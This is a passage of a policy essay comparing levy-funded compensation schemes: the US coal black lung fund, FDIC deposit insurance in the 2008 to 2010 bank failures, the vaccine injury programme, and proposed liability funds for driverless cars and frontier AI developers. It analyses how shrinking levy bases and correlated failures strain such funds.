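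The fund's money comes mainly from a tax that producers pay on each ton of coal they sell in the United States. They pay nothing on lignite, a cheap brown coal, or on exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing. The rate depends on whether the coal comes from an underground or a surface mine, and the tax cannot exceed a set share of the price.

| Period | Underground coal, per ton | Surface coal, per ton | Most the tax can take |
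|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 1981 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% of the price |
| 1982 to early 1986 | $1.00 | $0.50 | 4% |
| 1986 to 2018 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |
| 2019 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
| 2020 and 2021 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |
| January to September 2022 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 2% |
| Since October 2022 | $1.10 | $0.55 | 4.4% |

Because of the limit, a surface mine that sells coal for less than $12.50 a ton owes 4.4% of the price instead of 55 cents a ton. About half of the taxed surface coal fell into this group in fiscal 2021. The levy on that coal depends on the market price as well as the tonnage. The top rate has been $1.10 a ton since 1986, while benefits rise with federal pay. The premium on nuclear reactors, by contrast, rises with inflation.

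### The debt came before the decline

The fund started with large bills and no savings. In fiscal 1980 it took in about $251 million and spent $726 million on benefits and administration, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2018). The Treasury lent it the difference, mostly in 30-year loans, at rates of about 6.5% to 13.9% over the fund's first decade. In 1985 interest alone came to $275 million, half of the fund's revenue. Congress doubled the tax in 1982 and later suspended interest for five years, but the fund still owed more than $3 billion by 1989.

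From 1990 the tax covered miners' benefits and administration in every year but one. The debt grew anyway, because the fund had to borrow to pay interest on earlier loans, and by 2008 it owed more than $10 billion. From 1979 to 2017, the fund collected more than it spent on benefits and administration, so the levy would have paid every claim if the loans had been interest-free.

The coal fund is a weaker example of base loss than it first appears, because heavy early claims and expensive loans created its debt. The debt was already at its worst in 2008, when American mines were still producing about 1.2 billion tons a year. Output fell later, which ruined the plan for repaying the debt.

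Congress made that plan in October 2008. It appropriated about $6.5 billion to cancel part of the debt, moved the rest into new bonds at interest rates between 1.4% and 4.5%, and kept the higher tax until the end of 2018. The recorded debt fell from $10.4 billion to $6.2 billion within a year. The drop was smaller than the amount Congress spent, probably because the law repaid old loans at their market value, which is higher than face value when an old loan pays 10% interest and new loans pay 4%. Officials at the Treasury and the Department of Labor expected the fund to be free of debt by 2040.

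### Fewer tons

By 2016 coal output had fallen to 728 million tons, so the levy's base had shrunk by 39% over eight years, or about 6% a year. This decline was slow, and everyone could see it happening. The officials blamed the lower tax revenue on the recession and on competition from other sources of energy. Miners' illness was not why power companies gave up coal, so the harm behind the fund's claims did not also shrink its base, as it would if a faulty update grounded a fleet of cars.

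Congress made the damage worse by letting the tax rate drop by about 55% for all of 2019 and again for nine months of 2022. The drop cut revenue per ton by a larger percentage than eight years of decline had cut tonnage.

GAO simulated the fund's future before the first of these cuts. If the lower rates stayed in place, the debt would reach about $15.4 billion by 2050, with a range of $6 billion to $27 billion depending on coal output and the number of new claims. Even if Congress abolished all benefits in 2019, the fund would owe $6.4 billion in 2050. Keeping the higher rates would balance the fund by 2050 only if taxpayers also cancelled $2.4 billion of debt. Raising those rates by a quarter would balance it with no cancellation, but GAO did not model the possibility that a higher tax could make power companies burn less coal. The same effect limits revenue in the example of a million AI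 units.

Congress made the higher rates permanent in 2022, so the $15.4 billion projection no longer reflects current law. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Black Lung Benefits Improvement Act Fact Sheet*, which promotes a 2025 bill, still says the debt will exceed $15 billion, without mentioning the assumption behind that projection.

The fund's finances are still poor. Szymendera and colleagues put its total debt at $4.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2021, and they expected the permanent rates to cover benefits and administration but not to repay the debt. The Department of Labor's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification, Black Lung Disability Trust Fund* supports this forecast. It budgets $116 million for benefits and $270 million for interest in fiscal 2026, and projects that receipts will cover benefits, administration and only about 15% of the cost of servicing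 the debt.

The Treasury covers the gap with short-term advances, and the fund repays each year's advances mostly by taking out new ones. It was due to repay $910 million in fiscal 2017. In fiscal 2026, it was due to repay $3.39 billion and would need $3.75 billion in new advances. The fund's borrowing has grown even though it supports fewer people. The Department expected it to pay about 8,700 beneficiaries in 2026, compared with about 14,600 in 2017, including those whose claims were under appeal.

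### Fewer companies

The fund also took on new claims as the coal industry shrank. Federal law lets a large coal company insure itself if it meets certain financial conditions and posts collateral with the Department of Labor. Between 2014 and 2016, three of these self-insured companies went bankrupt, and the fund became responsible for paying their miners' benefits. The Department estimated those benefits at about $865 million, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020). That is nearly twice what the fund took in during 2017, though the payments will be spread over many years.

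The Department had been slow to see how much it was taking on. In June 2019, GAO told Congress that the Department's data showed a transfer of just over $310 million. Within eight months the estimate had almost tripled. Another 22 self-insured companies were still mining coal, and the Department had not reviewed them regularly. GAO found that some of them had collateral tens of millions of dollars below the benefits they were likely to owe.

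GAO recommended closer supervision. According to its *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2021), the pandemic and a policy review by the new administration had delayed the reform by December 2021.

A bankruptcy does not have to reduce coal tax revenue, since a new owner may keep the mine open and pay tax on the same tons. But the fund loses the retention, which was the company's promise to pay its own miners first. That promise depended on the company's finances and collateral. If an AI law relied on retentions, officials would need to check developers' collateral while those businesses were still healthy.

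Brookings' *Black Lung Policy Brief* (2021) describes how falling coal output reduces the fund's tax revenue while bankruptcies add to the claims it must pay. Both problems come from weak demand for coal. In the Basel Committee's terms, this is general wrong-way risk, because the cause is market conditions rather than the harm the fund pays for.

### Why so many banks failed together

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) charges banks a regular premium, called an assessment, and repays insured depositors when a bank fails. No bank failed in 2005 or 2006, and three failed in 2007. The Congressional Research Service (2014) counts 25 failures in 2008, 140 in 2009 and 157 in 2010.

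These failures were correlated. The FDIC's history of the period, *Crisis and Response*, traces the crisis to the housing boom and bust, a financial system that had become concentrated, interconnected and opaque, and new products that tied American homebuyers to investors around the world. Banks in Georgia and Nevada could have different managers and customers and still fail in the same year, because both had lent against property whose price was falling.

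The fund entered the crisis with thin savings, partly because the law had limited what it could charge banks. From 1996 to 2006, Congress barred the FDIC from charging healthy banks while the fund held at least $1.25 for every $100 of insured deposits. As a result, at least 90% of banks paid nothing at any given time during a decade of prosperity, according to the FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*. A new law let the FDIC charge every bank from 2007, but it also gave credits to banks that had helped rebuild the insurance funds in the 1990s, and the credits offset much of the income. At the end of 2007, the fund held $1.22 per $100 of insured deposits.

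It had $52.8 billion in March 2008. By the end of 2009 its balance was minus $20.9 billion.

The fund still had cash when its balance was negative, because the FDIC subtracts expected losses from the balance. At the end of 2009 it had set aside $44 billion for banks that it thought would fail. But the fund's liquid assets had also fallen, from about $53 billion to just under $30 billion in the year to June 2009, and that September the agency forecast that it would need more cash than it had starting in early 2010. An AI fund could be in the same position a few weeks after a fleet-wide fault, with cash on hand but much larger claims on the way.

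### Three years of premiums in one day

The FDIC first charged banks more. From the start of 2009 it raised every bank's rate by 7 cents per $100 of deposits, so the safest banks paid 12 to 14 cents instead of 5 to 7. In September it collected a special assessment of $5.5 billion, based mostly on each bank's assets.

The FDIC charged this post-event assessment in a quarter when American banks and savings institutions together lost $3.7 billion. If the whole charge counted against that quarter's earnings, they would have made a small pre-tax profit without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Loss Exposure and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* notes that raising premiums in a banking downturn drew attention to their procyclical bias, meaning that they rise when banks can least afford them. The special assessment also missed its goal, because the fund's balance went below zero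 that same month.

The agency then tried a new approach, collecting banks' ordinary premiums in advance. On December 30, 2009, it collected $45.7 billion to cover the last quarter of 2009 and all of 2010, 2011 and 2012. The banks owed no more than before, but they had to pay sooner.

Accounting rules made prepayment much easier for banks to bear than a second special assessment. A bank records a special assessment as an immediate cost, which reduces its profit and capital, but it records a prepayment as an asset and writes it off over the quarters it covers. Regulators treated that asset as risk-free, so banks needed no extra capital to hold it. The American Bankers Association supported the plan.

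Banks also had the cash to prepay. They had built up their reserves after short-term lending markets froze in 2008. Even after the prepayment, they held an average of 8% of their assets in cash and balances at other institutions, compared with 5% before the crisis. Because this money was idle, the agency expected that collecting it would not affect lending much.

In effect, the banks gave the fund an interest-free loan and were repaid in future insurance. The prepayment solved the cash shortage but did not raise the fund's balance, because the FDIC had to earn the money quarter by quarter. From then on, the fund had at least $34 billion in liquid assets at the end of every month. The FDIC also conserved cash by promising to cover part of any later losses on the loans that buyers of failed banks took over, so the buyers needed less money up front. By 2013 the FDIC had collected more than it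 needed, and American Banker's *FDIC to Refund Nearly $6B in Overpaid Assessments* reported that the agency would return about $5.7 billion.

The FDIC could have borrowed from the Treasury instead. In 2009 Congress raised the agency's credit line from $30 billion to $100 billion, and to as much as $500 billion until the end of 2010. The agency did not draw on it because a loan would have brought in cash without improving the fund's balance, and banks would eventually have had to pay the interest. The agency also wanted the fund to remain visibly the industry's own, and had decided to keep the credit line for unforeseen losses.

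The credit line was still useful. The FDIC had first proposed a special assessment of 20 cents per $100 of deposits, and the larger line was one of two things that allowed it to charge less. With that backstop, it could let the fund run close to empty instead of charging banks more when they were weakest. The coal fund, by contrast, has used its Treasury loans as ordinary income for more than four decades.

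In April 2011 the FDIC also changed the levy base, as Congress had required, from a bank's domestic deposits to its assets minus its tangible equity, which is roughly everything it has funded with borrowed money. The agency lowered the rates to keep the total the same, so the change did not help close the fund's deficit. It shifted premiums towards large banks, which rely less on deposits. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets had been paying about 30% of the premiums while holding 20% of the industry's assets, and their share of the premiums fell to 20%. The change also made it harder for banks to reduce the levy by borrowing in other ways instead of taking deposits.

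The FDIC has since set a long-term target of $2 per $100 of insured deposits. It simulated the years 1950 to 2010 and found that steady, moderate premiums would have kept the fund above zero through both banking crises in that period, but only if the fund had held more than $2 per $100 before each one began. Two crises are not much evidence for the size of the next one, but the result suggests that a fund has to save heavily in years without a crisis, when healthy banks had been paying nothing.

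### Why the bank levy came back

The bank fund's balance turned positive again in the second quarter of 2011. Most of the payers survived. Of the roughly 8,500 banks and savings institutions insured at the end of 2007, 489 failed over the next six years, fewer than 6%. After the refund, the prepaid premiums work out to about $12 billion a year, so the fund's $20.9 billion deficit was less than two years' income. The coal fund's $4.6 billion debt in 2021 was about fifteen years' income, and it needed nearly all of that income for benefits, administration and interest.

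The deposits also survived when banks failed. When a bank fails, the FDIC usually finds another bank to take over its deposits, or repays the customers, who then deposit the money at another bank. Either way, another member soon pays premiums on much the same money. In the formula for base loss, r, the share of lost use that rivals take over, is close to 1, so δ stays near zero however many banks close.

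Deposit insurance also helps protect its own levy base, because people who know they will get their money back have little reason to empty their accounts when they hear bad news about banks. A fund for AI accidents has no such effect, because a passenger who knows that the injured will be compensated may still refuse to get into a self-driving car.

The surviving banks also had to keep paying premiums for as long as they stayed in banking. Every American bank and savings association must carry deposit insurance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Deposit and Share Insurance*. Power companies, by contrast, could avoid the coal tax by burning gas.

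The bank levy's record looks better than it otherwise would because the government did a great deal in those years to keep the largest banks alive, including using its emergency powers over systemic risk for the first time. The count of 489 failures leaves out banks that stayed open with such help. If several of the largest had closed, both the losses and the gap in the levy base would have been far bigger. *Deposit Insurance* is the FDIC's own account of its decisions, so its favorable judgment of them is unsurprising, but the figures for cash and for the fund's balance support that judgment.

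### How much a shrinking levy can borrow

The difference between the two funds comes down to whether the levy base outlives the loss. A short calculation makes this more exact. Suppose that next year a levy will bring in a surplus S over current claims, that the surplus then shrinks by a fraction g every year, and that lenders charge interest at a rate i. The largest debt the levy can ever repay is

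S / (i + g).

At 4% interest, a levy with a surplus of $100 million a year can support $2.5 billion of debt if its base is stable. If the surplus shrinks by 6% a year, the rate at which coal output fell after 2008, it can support only $1 billion. If the surplus halves every year, it can support about $185 million, and no lender who understood this would lend much more.

The surplus can also shrink faster than the base. A fund that collects $300 million and pays out $200 million in claims has $100 million left for its debt. If the base falls by 6%, the fund loses $18 million, which is 18% of the surplus. At that pace, the debt it could support would fall to about $450 million. This effect was somewhat weaker for the coal fund because its number of beneficiaries was also falling.

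A fund can borrow safely against a levy base that stops for a while and then comes back, as long as the lender is patient. Borrowing is dangerous when the base keeps shrinking while interest accumulates. Right after an AI failure, nobody would know whether the base was going to recover. Cruise, for example, described its stoppage as a pause, but its driverless cars never returned.

The choice of unit would greatly affect g. Developers often replace an AI model within a year or two, so a levy on the use of one model would lose its base quickly even if nothing went wrong. A levy on everything a developer sells would last longer, and a levy on all the developers in a market longer still. Proposals to cover AI liability through guaranty associations, in which surviving firms pay the claims against a failed one, likewise depend on enough firms remaining and being unable to leave.

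Prepayment would be harder for an AI fund to copy than borrowing. Prepayment worked in 2009 because thousands of banks had idle cash and expected to be in business three years later. After an AI failure, the developer at fault could hardly pay three years of levies in advance, so most of the cash would have to come from its rivals. They would be lending to the fund without knowing whether their own models had the same flaw.

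## The vaccine injury levy and the driverless-car funds modelled on it

The United States taxes each dose of sixteen kinds of routine vaccine and uses the money to compensate the few people those vaccines injure. Law scholars who propose compensation funds for driverless cars often cite this fund as a precedent. But their plans lack the large reserve and the income from many unrelated products that make the vaccine fund hard to empty.

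### Seventy-five cents for each disease

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. By then, parents had filed a wave of lawsuits over childhood vaccines, some manufacturers had left the market and others had raised their prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organisation KFF.

The tax is 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, according to *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025), from the agency that runs the programme. A combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is therefore taxed at $2.25 a dose. The rate does not depend on how many claims a vaccine produces, so the tax does not reward a manufacturer for making a safer product.

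People who think a vaccine injured them file a petition with a federal court, where officials called special masters decide the case. Petitioners do not have to show that anyone was careless. The official Vaccine Injury Table lists 14 injuries, the vaccines that can cause each one and the period within which the first symptom must appear. If a case fits the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the evidence points to another cause. If it does not fit, the petitioner has to prove the link.

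The fund pays medical costs, lost wages, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It usually pays the petitioner's lawyer too, even if the claim fails. Petitioners may reject the decision and, with some restrictions, sue in an ordinary court.

The table largely determines how much the fund owes. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from the injection itself to it. Petitions averaged 466 a year in fiscal 2005 to 2014 and 1,238 a year over the next eleven years. The share of decided claims that succeeded rose from 28% in fiscal 2006 to 2015 to 77% in the following decade. KFF suggests the wider table explains part of both increases. Shoulder injuries cost relatively little, which probably helped keep the average award below $500,000.

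By September 30, 2025, the programme had awarded $4.89 billion in 12,409 payments, and the fund still held $4.66 billion. Rizek puts the balance at $4.70 billion two months later. In fiscal 2025 the tax raised $131 million and the reserve earned $169 million in interest. The programme spent $314 million, so the fund would have run a deficit without $63 million in refunds. If sales of every taxed vaccine stopped, and spending and interest rates stayed the same, the reserve would last more than twenty years.

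The fund could save this much partly because it started without old claims to pay. It covers only vaccines given after September 30, 1988, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation. The government paid for earlier injuries out of general revenue. The coal fund had to pay large claims from the start and borrowed to do so.

### Proposals to change the programme

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in 2025 that the programme had fallen into inefficiency and "outright corruption", and promised to overhaul it. KFF notes that he gave no evidence. *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Skepticism Is Entering a New Phase*, a Bloomberg Government editorial from February 2026, said he seemed intent on dismantling the programme. He can propose changes to the injury table, but he must by law consult an advisory commission for at least 90 days and the public for 180.

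Covering more injuries could drain the fund even if vaccination did not fall. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *VICP works. That’s why trial lawyers want to destroy it* cites an unnamed study that estimated covering autism would cost nearly $100 billion at first and about $30 billion a year after that. If those figures are right, the initial cost would be more than twenty times the fund's reserve. To raise $30 billion a year from the same number of doses, the tax would have to rise from 75 cents to about $170. However, the programme has already dismissed a large group of autism claims because it found no credible evidence that vaccines were the cause.

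Contrary to the article's warning, taxpayers would not have to pay under present law if the money ran out, because claims can be paid only from the trust fund. If the fund runs short, it pays claims in full in the order in which they became final, and the remaining claimants wait. The vaccine levy has no backstop, although Congress could vote for one.

A House bill from July 2026 would instead strengthen the fund by raising the tax to $2.20 a dose, according to PolicyRisk. It would also extend the tax to vaccines against COVID-19, RSV (a respiratory virus), dengue and shingles once the health department lists them for compensation. At fiscal 2025 volumes, the higher rate alone would bring in about $384 million a year, enough to cover that year's spending without any interest income. The bill would also require the government to estimate the cost of clearing the backlog of claims. Current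 law allows only eight special masters, and cases generally take two to three years.

### RotaShield

In 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the government had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into another and can block it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Researchers later estimated the risk at roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants.

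RotaShield left the market entirely, and no rival could take over its sales because the next rotavirus vaccine did not reach the American market until 2006. But RotaShield contributed very little to the levy. The tax on 1.5 million doses comes to about $1.1 million, less than 1% of what the vaccine tax raised in fiscal 2025. Parents continued to have their children vaccinated against polio, measles and other diseases, and each of those doses still brought in tax revenue.

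The tax on RotaShield could not have covered compensation for the people the vaccine injured. If the programme had awarded $500,000 to each of 100 families, the bill would have been $50 million, more than forty times the total tax on the vaccine. A levy on many products can cover such a bill because buyers of the other products contribute too.

The claims rules needed more changes than the finances. The programme normally compensates only injuries whose effects last more than six months, and many of these infants had surgery and recovered sooner. In 2000 Congress extended eligibility to injuries that required a hospital stay and an operation. Lawmakers also had to keep rotavirus vaccines on the list of taxable products, because the fund can compensate only injuries from vaccines that are taxable at the time of payment. An AI law with a similar rule would leave victims without compensation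 if it stopped taxing a product after the developer withdrew it.

Losing the influenza vaccine would strain the fund much more. Many people take it every year, and Rizek reports that it accounts for the vast majority of recent claims. The fund could lose a large part of its tax income while claims for past injuries were still arriving, though new injuries from the vaccine would stop and the reserve would give Congress years to respond.

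### The pandemic programme

A 2005 law protects manufacturers and distributors from lawsuits over vaccines and drugs used in a public health emergency. The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program pays people with serious injuries from these products, using whatever money Congress appropriates each year rather than a levy. KFF could find little information on how much, if any, the program's dedicated fund contains.

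A levy would have suited emergency vaccines badly. Such a vaccine may be new, reach most of the population within months and then go almost unused, leaving little time to build up the fund before claims arrived. A fault in the vaccine would also affect nearly everyone paying the levy, as would a fault in an AI model that dominates its market.

Appropriations avoid that problem, but the compensation has not been generous. By March 1, 2026, the programme had received 14,733 claims and decided about half of them. It had found 135 eligible and paid 81, totalling just over $13 million. Staff at the health department decide claims without a judge or hearings. Claimants pay their own lawyers and cannot appeal to a court. There is no injury table for COVID-19 vaccines, so each claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury.

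The ordinary 75-cent tax on the 670 million COVID-19 vaccine doses given by May 2023 would have raised about $500 million, far more than the pandemic programme has paid. If the ordinary programme had handled the 10,981 COVID-19 vaccine claims, accepted its usual 48% and paid its average award of about $394,000, it would have paid about $2.1 billion, about four times what the tax would have raised. This is only a rough indication, because nobody knows how many of those claims would have met the ordinary programme's standard. It suggests that a levy on the new vaccines alone could have run short, while the ordinary fund's existing reserve could have covered the cost.

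COVID-19 vaccines remain under the pandemic programme until the end of 2029. KFF notes that Congress designed the programme for smaller emergencies, not for a vaccination campaign lasting years.

### Four funds for driverless cars

Schroll (2015), in *Splitting the Bill*, proposed a national insurance fund that would work like Social Security, with taxes going into a trust fund and an agency paying claims. Pearl (2019), in *Compensation at the Crossroads*, modelled a victim fund directly on the vaccine programme. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin based their outline of "manufacturer enterprise responsibility" on workers' compensation in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018). Totaro and Raso (2025) offer "just a sketch" of a proposal in *Navigating the future*, a short piece from the Brookings Institution.

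| Proposal | Who pays | What the charge depends on | What the fund covers | Whether victims may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroll | Riders, car-sharing companies and manufacturers | Use, fleet size and cars produced | Injuries and property damage | No, if every car in the crash was driverless |
| Pearl | Buyer and seller, half each | Each car sold | Injury and death | Yes, after rejecting the fund's award |
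| Abraham and Rabin | Manufacturers | Market share, later each firm's claims record | Injury and death | No, except in cases that warrant punitive damages |
| Totaro and Raso | Manufacturers that join, perhaps with federal money | Possibly miles driven | Injury and death, with details left open | Yes, if they stay out of the fund |

These differences partly reflect different assumptions about the future. Schroll assumes that nearly all cars are driverless and that people mostly share them. Abraham and Rabin would start their scheme when a quarter of registered vehicles, about 70 million in the United States, can drive without human help. Pearl would start at once but exclude cars that need a human ready to take over, because a driver's mistake is more likely to cause their crashes.

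Abraham and Rabin describe their proposed benefits in the most detail. Victims would get unlimited medical costs, up to $1 million in lost wages, up to $500,000 for permanent or long-term injuries and up to $1 million for a death. The scheme would not pay for injuries caused by an owner's own negligence, such as failing to install a software update. Car insurers would pass claims to the fund for a commission, so that victims would not have to deal with a distant government office.

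Pearl is the only one of the four to estimate a tax per car. She starts from about 35,000 fatal crashes and 2.4 million injuries a year, and assumes that driverless cars would prevent 94% of them. She counts 1,050 fatal crashes at $1.4 million each and 72,000 injuries at $7,000 each, for a total of about $2 billion a year. That comes to $270 per car if Americans buy 7.4 million driverless cars a year, as one forecast expects by 2040, or $800 if they buy only 2.5 million.

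Pearl's figures appear to contain a mistake. If driverless cars prevent 94% of crashes, 6% remain, which is 2,100 fatal crashes and 144,000 injuries, twice her numbers. The yearly cost would be nearly $4 billion and the tax about $530 or $1,580 per car. The higher figure is slightly above the $1,500 that she treats as a pessimistic limit. It also overstates the need, because it is based on charging 2.5 million buyers for the accidents of a country where every car is already driverless. Pearl calls the calculation extremely speculative.

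### What the four funds would collect from a grounded fleet

None of the four proposals explains how its fund would pay if the whole fleet stopped running, but their charging rules allow a fair guess.

Under Schroll's plan, riders would stop paying as soon as the fleet was grounded. Manufacturers would stop paying if they stopped making cars. Car-sharing companies would still owe money only if the law counted parked cars as part of the fleet, and Schroll does not say whether it would. She would also raise the rate for companies whose cars crash more often than average. That encourages safety in normal times, but after a grounding it would mean a higher rate for a company with little or no income.

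Schroll argues that a national fund would be cheap because more members mean lower premiums, but extra members help little when all the cars share a software fault.

Pearl's tax has a different weakness because it is collected only once per car. If a model were grounded, the fund would keep the money already collected, but few people would buy a suspect model, so new income would stop. The tax also suits robotaxis poorly. At $1,000 each, the 3,871 cars in Waymo's June 2026 recall would have paid the fund less than $4 million, enough to cover only two deaths at Pearl's figure of $1.4 million each.

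Abraham and Rabin's scheme might hold up better if a company's cars were grounded. If the fund first worked out how much it needed and then split that sum among companies by market share, as Japan splits its nuclear contributions, a grounding would change who paid without reducing the total. But Abraham and Rabin do not say whether the fund would set a total first. If market share meant the current year's sales, a company that had stopped selling would owe nothing and its rivals would pay its victims. Once the fund had enough data to charge each company for its own claims, the company with the grounded cars would get the largest bill just when it was least able to pay.

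They expect the cost of their scheme to be "more predictable and steady" than the threat of lawsuits. They also expect software to become largely uniform across vehicles, and argue that this will make it hard for juries to decide whether a safer design was possible. They do not consider that the same uniformity could make thousands of cars fail together.

Totaro and Raso suggest a charge on miles driven, which would raise nothing from a grounded fleet. Their fund might still have federal money, but they leave the government's share for Congress to decide. They would exclude manufacturers that commit fraud or deliberately break safety rules. California's regulator accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, so such a rule might have left Cruise's victims to sue a company that was about to close.

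A reserve would help with all of these problems, but none of the four plans calls for one on the scale of the vaccine fund's. Pearl sets her tax to match the fund's yearly payouts, and Schroll wants to raise only enough to pay the actual cost of accidents. A fund that pays out the $2 billion it collects each year builds up no reserve for a fleet-wide failure.

### Whether a fund should replace lawsuits

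Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that Congress should not take away people's right to sue developers of driverless cars. He mainly disputes the fear that lawsuits could ruin the industry. By late March 2021, after several years of testing on public roads, California had recorded 295 collisions involving driverless cars. Victims would also find it hard to combine their cases, because crashes differ in the weather, the road, the car's design and other people's actions. Crash injuries usually show up at once, so developers need not fear thousands of unknown future claimants, as asbestos companies did. Johnson recalls that lawyers once predicted a similar flood of claims over nanotechnology, but it never came.

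Neither Cruise's suspension nor Waymo's recalls involved mass injury claims, and Waymo has kept expanding without a special fund. This weakens Totaro and Raso's claim that uncertainty over liability is a central obstacle to driverless cars. But they worry most about smaller companies, which lack the financial backing Waymo gets from Alphabet.

Johnson's argument that mass claims are unlikely is less convincing for correlated failures, such as those caused by a faulty update, than for ordinary crashes. If the same error caused hundreds of crashes on one day, the victims' cases would share a central question about what was wrong with the software, and a court would have more reason to hear them together. The victims' injuries would still differ, but a developer that lost once on the shared question could then face all of their claims.

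He also lists what people would lose if they could no longer sue. A trial gives victims a public hearing, which some want more than money. It can force a company to disclose what it knew about a danger. Courts can give weight to voluntary safety standards, which matters because federal rules for driverless cars were largely voluntary when he wrote. He argues that developers would also have less reason to make their cars safe without the threat of a lawsuit.

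The proponents have partial answers to Johnson, though three of the four wrote before he did, and Totaro and Raso do not mention him. Abraham and Rabin would eventually charge each manufacturer for the injuries its cars cause, including those that no jury would blame on a defect, which could give manufacturers a stronger reason to prevent accidents than lawsuits do. Pearl would admit to the fund only manufacturers that share safety data and make the improvements regulators require. So Johnson goes too far when he writes that a near-exclusive fund would remove all deterrence. His argument about public hearings and disclosure is stronger, because reports to a regulator need not become public.

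Johnson groups Pearl's plan with funds that would be victims' only practical remedy, although Pearl would let victims reject an award and go to court. His objection applies more directly to Schroll's plan and to Abraham and Rabin's. He also worries about optional funds if they give people strong reasons to avoid the courts.

Johnson disputes the vaccine comparison because most Americans choose to be vaccinated and share both the protection and the small risk, whereas a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi may never have ridden in one or been able to afford to. He adds that regulators test vaccines thoroughly before approving them, and that lawsuits could drive vaccine makers out of the market more easily because their profit margins are thin. He accepts that a ban on lawsuits might make sense one day, if driverless transport became cheap and widely available and the federal government certified its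 safety.

The vaccine programme also has a large reserve to pay the compensation it promises victims. If Congress barred lawsuits but the car fund had no reserve, people injured in a fleet-wide failure would have to wait for levies from cars that were not running. The right to sue would give them another source of money, though only up to the value of the company they sued. Lawsuits could also worsen the fund's shortage, because victims who won early could take money the company would otherwise have paid in levies.

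## Proposals for a fund paid by AI developers

The driverless-car plans each cover one product. Other proposals would make the companies that train large AI models pay for catastrophes, whatever product the model was running in. Most would raise money for victims after a disaster, or leave insurers and the government to provide it. Only the oldest proposal would have the industry build a reserve for victims in advance.

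### A nuclear-style scheme with layers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, published *Underwriting the Agent Economy* in July 2026. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, and his co-authors include employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The report gives $500 million as the site insurance for American nuclear reactors and about $13 billion as the industry layer above it. It separately puts the largest catastrophe that private insurers could absorb, with some strain, in the low tens of billions. CSIS seems to have misread these figures when it says the report sketches an AI version of American nuclear law, with about $500 million of private cover first and then an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The report does include a diagram of layers for AI, but a note warns that its proportions are illustrative.

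The report's chapter on catastrophes recommends exploring a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders, so that the leading developers would in effect insure each other. The government would cover losses too large for the mutual. The report says the government already does this for reactors, although Congress has promised no fixed sum there. In exchange, the government could demand security measures or premiums. The report suggests spending those premiums on programmes to manage disruption from AI, and does not mention saving them for victims. The chapter does not set out how much each developer would pay, on what basis or when.

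CSIS is clearer about the order of payment. Developers or their insurers would pay first, then the whole industry through post-event assessments, and finally the federal government. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the law but wait for a national database of AI incidents before committing money, because a backstop without loss data would be "authorized in the dark". The database would help to price common losses, such as wrong refunds given by chatbots, but would be much less useful for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened. Congress could therefore wait years and still have to guess how large such a loss would be.

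CSIS also wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the total loss must be and which official certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. Merck and the insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied, and didn't settle until January 2024.

An AI trigger could be harder to apply, because someone would have to establish that the shared model caused the losses and not the software each customer had built around it. The AIUC report describes how an investigator might do this for one claim by running the same prompts on the bare model, checking any data the customer used to retrain it, and looking for instructions that put the model under inappropriate pressure. This depends on the customer having kept detailed logs, and a fleet-wide failure could produce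 thousands of such claims.

CSIS does not explain what would happen if several developers could not pay their assessments. Suppose the private cover is $500 million, five developers owe $4 billion each, and the government pays only for losses above $20.5 billion. If a failure costs $25 billion and two of the developers are bankrupt, the other three pay $12 billion in total instead of the $20 billion owed by all five. The government pays $4.5 billion and the victims are $8 billion short, unless the law also makes the government responsible for unpaid assessments.

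### Rivals pay what the failed firm cannot

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the other leading developers must pay the rest. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations. His scheme has no reserve, so the other developers would be assessed after the catastrophe.

Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman would estimate this from the firm's computing power, its revenue from AI products and the number of parameters in its models, which are the values that a model learns in training. If the damages are L, the failed firm can pay A, and firm i has a risk score of rᵢ, then firm i owes

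rᵢ / R × (L − A),

where R is the combined score of the firms that can still pay.

Suppose five developers have scores of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10. The first causes $100 billion in damage and can pay $40 billion. The other four divide the remaining $60 billion in proportion to their scores, paying about $21.4 billion, $17.1 billion, $12.9 billion and $8.6 billion.

If the same fault has also bankrupted the second firm, which can then pay nothing, the smallest firm's bill rises to $13.3 billion. If the smallest firm has only $10 billion, it fails too, and the last two firms must pay $50 billion between them. The larger of the two, which did not cause the disaster, owes $28.6 billion instead of $17.1 billion.

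Friedman does not mention a limit, like the one in nuclear law, on what an innocent firm would owe. His shorter account in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* leaves the definitions of which firms belong and which events count to his full paper.

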